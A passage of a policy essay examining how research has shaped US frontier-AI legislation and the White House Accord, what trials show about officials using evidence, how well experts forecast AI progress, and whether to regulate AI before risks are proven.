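The differences mostly favor developers. Evaluators would only have to register with the Commerce Department, while the House draft makes them qualify for a license. The government could block a model only if it posed a near-term risk of mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage. Only Commerce could seek the block, and it would have to persuade a federal judge. Anthropic has an obvious interest in such limits, since export controls led it to take down two of its models in June. There is also a principled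 case for them, because an official who can stop any model could abuse that power. The bill would also override some state laws, but The Next Web reported that Anthropic called that wording "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that companies signed with President Trump on September 29, 2026, shows even less visible influence from research. Reuters reported in December that six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later, so the companies will have hired auditors before anyone has settled what to check. The Accord can still take effect sooner than a law, and it could give Congress some early evidence on whether outside audits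 find anything.

### What research did not change

The draft's definition of catastrophic risk does not account for some of the best evidence on biological weapons. It counts a model's help with a weapon only if that help "is not publicly available". But in Zhang and colleagues' 2026 study, models probably helped beginners partly by finding and explaining published facts. A developer could argue that such help falls outside the definition, even if it is what an attacker most needs.

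Research has had even less effect on the debate over whether federal law should override state laws. The June draft would have barred states for three years from enforcing laws that specifically regulate how companies develop AI models. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, had estimated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Nearly all of this would be extra tax revenue from an assumed increase in AI use, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The AFL-CIO, the main federation of unions, and Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, opposed the provision because they did not want states to lose the power to act.

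Then Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November. On November 19 Trahan published an outline of a revised FRONTIER Act that would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. It would also let federal officials order a developer to fix inadequate safeguards, which the June draft had left to later rules. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) cites a Politico report that the revised act would add audits of AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him.

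She had not released the full text by the end of November. Lieu, who will join the House Democratic leadership in January, is writing a rival bill that would also let states go further, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The FRONTIER Act will lapse unless Congress passes it by early January. A new version would still need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto. In March, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard".

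## Whether research changes decisions and whether experts forecast AI well

Nobody can observe what the White House or the Senate would have done about AI in 2023 without the outside research. Experiments on other subjects come closer to answering that kind of question, because researchers give randomly chosen officials a finding or an expert to talk to and compare them with officials who got neither.

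Such experiments can measure whether officials cite research, whether they make a different decision, or whether the public ends up better off. These outcomes are easy to confuse, but a bill can cite ten good studies and never become law, and a city can adopt a policy that worked elsewhere and see no benefit.

### Whether Congress cites more research

For *Lawmakers' use of scientific evidence can be improved* (2021), Crowley, Scott and colleagues randomly divided 96 congressional offices into two groups in 2019. In one group, a policy specialist asked staff what they needed to know about children and families, then arranged meetings with researchers who knew the subject. The researchers could write a brief, testify or comment on the wording of a bill. The other group received only research materials that were already public.

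Afterwards, the offices with access to researchers valued research for understanding issues (conceptual use) 7 percent more than the other offices did. They did not value it significantly more for deciding what to do or for defending a position. About 23 percent more of them introduced a child or family bill containing research language in the six months after the program began. The two groups had not differed in the six months before.

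This is good evidence that access to experts changes what congressional offices write, but the effect was modest. If the groups were the same size, 23 percent more means a difference of about six offices, or about eleven if the researchers meant percentage points. The measure was also generous, because Crowley and colleagues counted bills that only called for new studies. They did not judge whether the research in a bill was sound. In a similar trial on AI, a bill that quoted the MIT paper on scientific discovery, which the university later disavowed, would have counted as a success.

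A better test for AI policy would measure whether training improves people's judgment of research. Stanford's AI institute could fill some places in its boot camp for congressional staff by lottery, then check whether those who attended were better than the other applicants at telling sound AI studies from flawed ones.

Officials also have to want research before they can use it. Guedes-Neto's *Bureaucratic Interest in Academic Evidence* describes an experiment in which researchers invited nearly 9,000 national officials in Peru, India and Tanzania to be trained on a website summarizing hundreds of randomized trials. The researchers varied who sent the invitation and what it said. Officials in Peru responded better to American messengers, as Hawkins also reported, but those in India and Tanzania did not. Telling officials that others in their ministry had already shown interest made them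 less interested. The experiment measured only interest in training, which comes before any of the three outcomes.

### Whether officials decide differently

Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021), in *How Research Affects Policy*, measured an actual decision. In their main experiment, they randomly chose about half of 1,818 Brazilian mayors attending a national convention in 2016 and invited them to a 45-minute session on letters that remind people to pay their taxes. Earlier trials had found that such letters work, and they are cheap to send.

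The researchers asked local officials 15 to 24 months later whether their municipality was sending the letters. About 32 percent of municipalities in the comparison group were, and attending the session raised the probability by 10 percentage points. Only 38 percent of the invited mayors attended, so being invited raised it by about 4 points on average. This is instrumental use, and the effect is large for a 45-minute talk, but it does not show whether people then paid more tax.

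A smaller experiment with 764 officials helps explain the result. Participants could give up lottery tickets to learn the findings of a study of early-childhood programs. On average they gave up tickets worth about $36, and they paid more for studies with more participants. Most then moved their estimates toward the study's result, though about a quarter did not change them. These officials cared more about sample size than the US local officials whom Spohn and colleagues surveyed, perhaps because they were paying for the answer.

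The mayors may have responded partly to who presented the evidence. A municipal association they trusted organized the session with researchers from universities including Harvard and Columbia, and Hjort and colleagues acknowledge that mayors might treat other sources differently. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of the evidence itself from source effects like those Doberstein found among Canadian analysts. Some mayors may also have needed only a reminder that the letters existed.

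### Whether the public benefits

DellaVigna, Kim and Linos (2024), in *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption*, studied 30 US cities that had already produced strong evidence themselves. The cities had run 73 randomized trials with the Behavioural Insights Team, which helps governments test small changes to letters and emails. For example, a city might test whether a simpler letter persuades more people to pay a traffic fine. The researchers later asked each city whether it was still using the version it had tested. They did not randomly assign anything to the cities, so their comparisons are weaker evidence of cause and effect than the Brazilian experiment.

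Cities kept using the new version after only 27 percent of the trials. The strength of the evidence made little difference. Cities adopted 30 percent of the versions that clearly worked and 25 percent of those that seemed to make things worse.

Whether the city already sent the letter mattered much more. Cities adopted the new version 67 percent of the time when the trial had changed an existing letter, but only 12 percent of the time when it had introduced a new one. DellaVigna and colleagues think the main reason is inertia, because someone must take charge of sending a new letter after the trial ends. City employees said attention from their leaders would help most and stronger evidence would be among the least helpful changes.

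The researchers estimate that the public got about a third of the possible benefit. Outcomes such as paying bills on time improved by an average of 0.89 percentage points, compared with 2.7 points if the cities had adopted every version that worked. This is the only one of the four studies that estimates results for the public, and the researchers assumed that the effects in the trials lasted.

Federal AI policy seems to have followed a similar pattern. The government assigned chip export controls to a bureau that already licensed exports and based the reporting duty in Biden's order on an existing defense law. Proposals to license AI developers would have needed new legislation, which Congress has not passed. These cases are too few to establish a rule, and licensing also had more powerful opponents. Still, a think tank may do more good by fitting its advice to an existing process than by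 adding another study.

### Why the results carry over poorly to AI risk

A city can send thousands of reminder letters, learn within months how many people paid, then change the wording and try again. Policymakers can't test a law against the worst AI risks this way, because a law meant to prevent a catastrophe looks the same in most years whether it works or not. There is also only one federal government, so researchers can't apply a law to half of it and compare the halves.

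Findings about AI also go out of date faster than findings about reminder letters. A letter that worked in 2016 will probably still work, but a program that in 2026 sent every congressional office RAND's 2023 null result on AI and biological attacks would have misled them.

Brazilian mayors could also adopt the letters largely on their own authority, whereas a member of Congress needs the agreement of two chambers and usually the president to pass a law. The experiments therefore support only the limited claim that officials will often use research when someone brings it to them in a convenient form. On AI, the quality of the resulting decisions then depends largely on whether the expert who brings the research is right.

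### How well experts predicted AI progress

The best records come from the Forecasting Research Institute, which collects predictions and scores them once the outcomes are known. Its 2022 tournament included 169 specialists and superforecasters (people who had been unusually accurate in earlier forecasting contests). *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that 38 of the tournament's 172 questions now have answers.

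*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger panel that the institute started in 2025. It began with 339 experts and 60 superforecasters. The experts came from universities, AI companies and policy organizations, and were chosen as people policymakers would be likely to consult. The table compares some forecasts from both projects with what happened. Percentages are the probabilities each group gave to each event.

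| Question | Experts | Superforecasters | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Asked in 2022: the score AI reached on MATH, a test of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% | Happened |
| Asked in 2022: the score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% | Happened |
| Asked in 2022: the score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% | Happened |
| Asked in 2022: gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | Happened in July 2025 |
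| Asked in 2025: AI solves or substantially helps solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2030 | 20.4% | 20.5% | Riemann hypothesis proved with AI in November 2026; prize undecided |
| Asked in spring 2026: longest software task AI can complete 80 percent of the time by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3.1 hours by May 8 |

Experts and superforecasters both underestimated AI progress in 2022. Experts gave the four outcomes an average probability of about 25 percent, and superforecasters gave them about 10 percent. All four outcomes depended on how quickly language models and similar systems improved, so the mistakes were not independent.

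In the same tournament, the forecasters were too optimistic about some other technologies. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to become much cheaper than it did, and machines to remove far more carbon dioxide from the air than they did. Across all subjects, the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Their individual forecasts did not beat a formula that extended the current trend, although many questions were about things that change slowly, which favors such a formula.

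The mathematics question is harder to judge. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, with the company's model Claude. Two independent groups confirmed the proof by computer the next day, according to the Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* (2026). OpenAI had already released a solution that September to another of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*.

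AI therefore achieved within about a year something the median expert had given a 20% chance of happening by 2030. The forecast may have been low partly because the question counts a problem as solved only when the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prizes, agrees. The institute's rules require publication, general acceptance by mathematicians and a wait of at least two years, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. The Clay institute has not decided whether to award the prize for the Riemann proof, according to the International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The answer to the forecasting question could therefore still be "no" in 2030, even though the proof was finished in 2026.

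Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who helps run the panel, gave a 40 percent chance by 2030, about twice the median. He was influenced most by a remark in early 2025 from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that his company might be a year and a half from solving one of the problems. Hassabis was roughly right about the date, though a competitor produced the first solution. Officials have good reason to distrust executives who sell AI, but discounting Hassabis entirely would have made a forecast on this question worse. Company leaders can see unreleased models that outside experts can't.

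The panel's spring 2026 survey shows how quickly a forecast can become outdated. The research group METR measures AI models by the length of the software tasks they can complete, in terms of the time human experts need. When the survey opened on April 20, the best model could complete 1.5-hour tasks 80 percent of the time. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a new Anthropic model, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). That was nearly the level experts had expected for the end of the year.

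Forecasts over shorter periods have been better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median one-year forecast was about right or fairly close on four of five tests, but 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skills. The author guessed that some respondents had not extended the existing trend. The underestimate is worrying for policy because Cybench was the only one of the five tests that directly involved a dangerous capability.

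Officials still have reason to listen to experts rather than trust their own instincts. On the questions settled so far from the 2022 tournament, a sample of educated members of the public was much less accurate than the experts or the superforecasters. In the later panel, the public expected slower AI progress than the experts did on most questions. Murphy and colleagues found no systematic difference between computer scientists, economists, people in industry and people in policy. An aide who calls a computer scientist instead of an economist may get a better explanation of how AI works, but probably not a better forecast. Combining many forecasts helped much more in 2022, when the group's median forecast was considerably more accurate than a typical member's.

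Open Philanthropy helped pay for the panel and, as a donor worried about advanced AI, might have welcomed predictions of rapid progress. Most panelists nevertheless rejected the short timelines of AI company leaders, who expected human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029. In the spring 2026 survey, the median expert gave an 80 percent chance that, before 2100, most panelists would agree that AI could outperform strong professionals at nearly all desk work for no more than five times the cost of human labor. The median forecast for when this would happen, if it did, was 2050. The rapid progress in mathematics doesn't prove that date wrong, because AI might remain much weaker at other work.

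AI systems can now make forecasts too. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems, but the margin was not statistically significant. A year earlier, the professionals had won clearly. A congressional office could therefore get a reasonable forecast from AI cheaply, at least on the kinds of questions these contests ask.

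### Why nobody can score forecasts of catastrophe

The institute found correlations close to zero between participants' accuracy on the 2022 tournament's short-term questions and the risks they predicted by 2100. Officials who turn to the forecasters who have been most accurate about AI so far should therefore not expect consistently higher or lower estimates of catastrophic risk than the other forecasters gave.

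Waiting a few more years will not help much in judging which experts forecast AI risk better. Suppose one expert gives a 1 percent chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 and another gives 0.1 percent. If no catastrophe happens, the first expert gave the correct outcome a 99 percent chance and the second gave it 99.9 percent. That slightly favors the second expert, but settling the disagreement would take centuries of such results, and AI would be a very different technology by then.

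An expert who correctly predicted the mathematics results may still misjudge how dangerous AI will be, because the danger also depends on how companies, governments and criminals behave. A weaker model that is misused could do far more damage than a model that can prove famous theorems but is well controlled by its developers.

Still, the underestimates matter for risk. Someone who thought in 2022 that a dangerous capability was 20 years away, and now expects it within five, has reason to worry more because society has less time to prepare, even if nothing else has changed. Officials can also score predictions about intermediate steps, such as whether a model helps beginners complete laboratory work, which the biological risk trials measured. Experts may disagree about which steps lead to disaster, but they could name those steps in advance.

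### Acting on uncertain evidence or waiting

Congress therefore has to decide how much evidence a rule needs when no one can check the most important probability. In the 2025 *Science* paper *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argued that evidence should inform AI policy and that policy should help produce evidence faster. For example, governments could protect outside researchers who test models for flaws and require companies to disclose more about their safety practices.

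Bommasani, who works at Stanford's AI institute, also wants scientists to agree on more before they advise governments. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) proposes that NeurIPS, the leading AI conference, learn from the UN's climate panel, which invites nominations from governments, holds repeated discussions and openly reports remaining disagreements. A similar process for AI would help an aide who now has to choose between two famous professors. But the climate panel took 37 years to publish six main reports, while METR's measure doubled during one three-week survey. NeurIPS also depends heavily on money from AI companies, though Bommasani thinks conflict-of-interest rules could manage this problem.

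*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), by Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, criticizes the demand for evidence before regulation. It argues that a high standard of proof leads governments to neglect the risks that are hardest to study, and that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries used calls for more evidence to delay regulation. It recommends that the first AI rules make risks easier to identify and study. In practice this is close to what the *Science* article recommends, so the two sides disagree less than the titles suggest. The harder question is whether the government should restrict a model before anyone has shown that it is dangerous.

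The case for waiting is strongest when a rule is expensive, hard to reverse and based on a claim that researchers could soon test. RAND's alarming interim report on biological weapons would have been a poor basis for a ban, because RAND's own experiment soon qualified its findings. Early rules can also favor the companies that helped write them, or lock in a legal measure, such as computing power, just as it becomes less useful.

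The case for acting early is strongest when the harm would be permanent and there might be no evidence of it until it happens. Waiting can also reward companies for not investigating whether their models are dangerous, since they hold much of the information that would show this. If experts tend to underestimate AI progress, a government that waits for them to agree may have less time to act than it expects.

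The two sides really differ over how likely a disaster is. Suppose a law costs $20 million a year and reduces the chance of a trillion-dollar disaster by a tenth. If that chance was 1 in 1,000 a year, the law prevents an average of $100 million in damage a year, but if it was 1 in 100,000, the law prevents only $1 million, which is less than it costs. Many years without a disaster would be compatible with either estimate.

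Rules that produce evidence and impose little burden, such as a duty to report safety incidents, are the easiest to defend because they can be worthwhile even if the risk turns out to be small. The power to stop a model's release does more harm when officials use it wrongly, so they should have better evidence about the particular model before using it, though not proof that a disaster will happen.

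Researchers can test some of these cheaper rules. California gives developers longer to report a safety incident than New York and Illinois do, so researchers could compare how many incidents companies report under each law and how useful the reports are. Companies may send every state the same report to save effort, which would weaken the comparison, and a federal deadline that replaced the state ones would end it.
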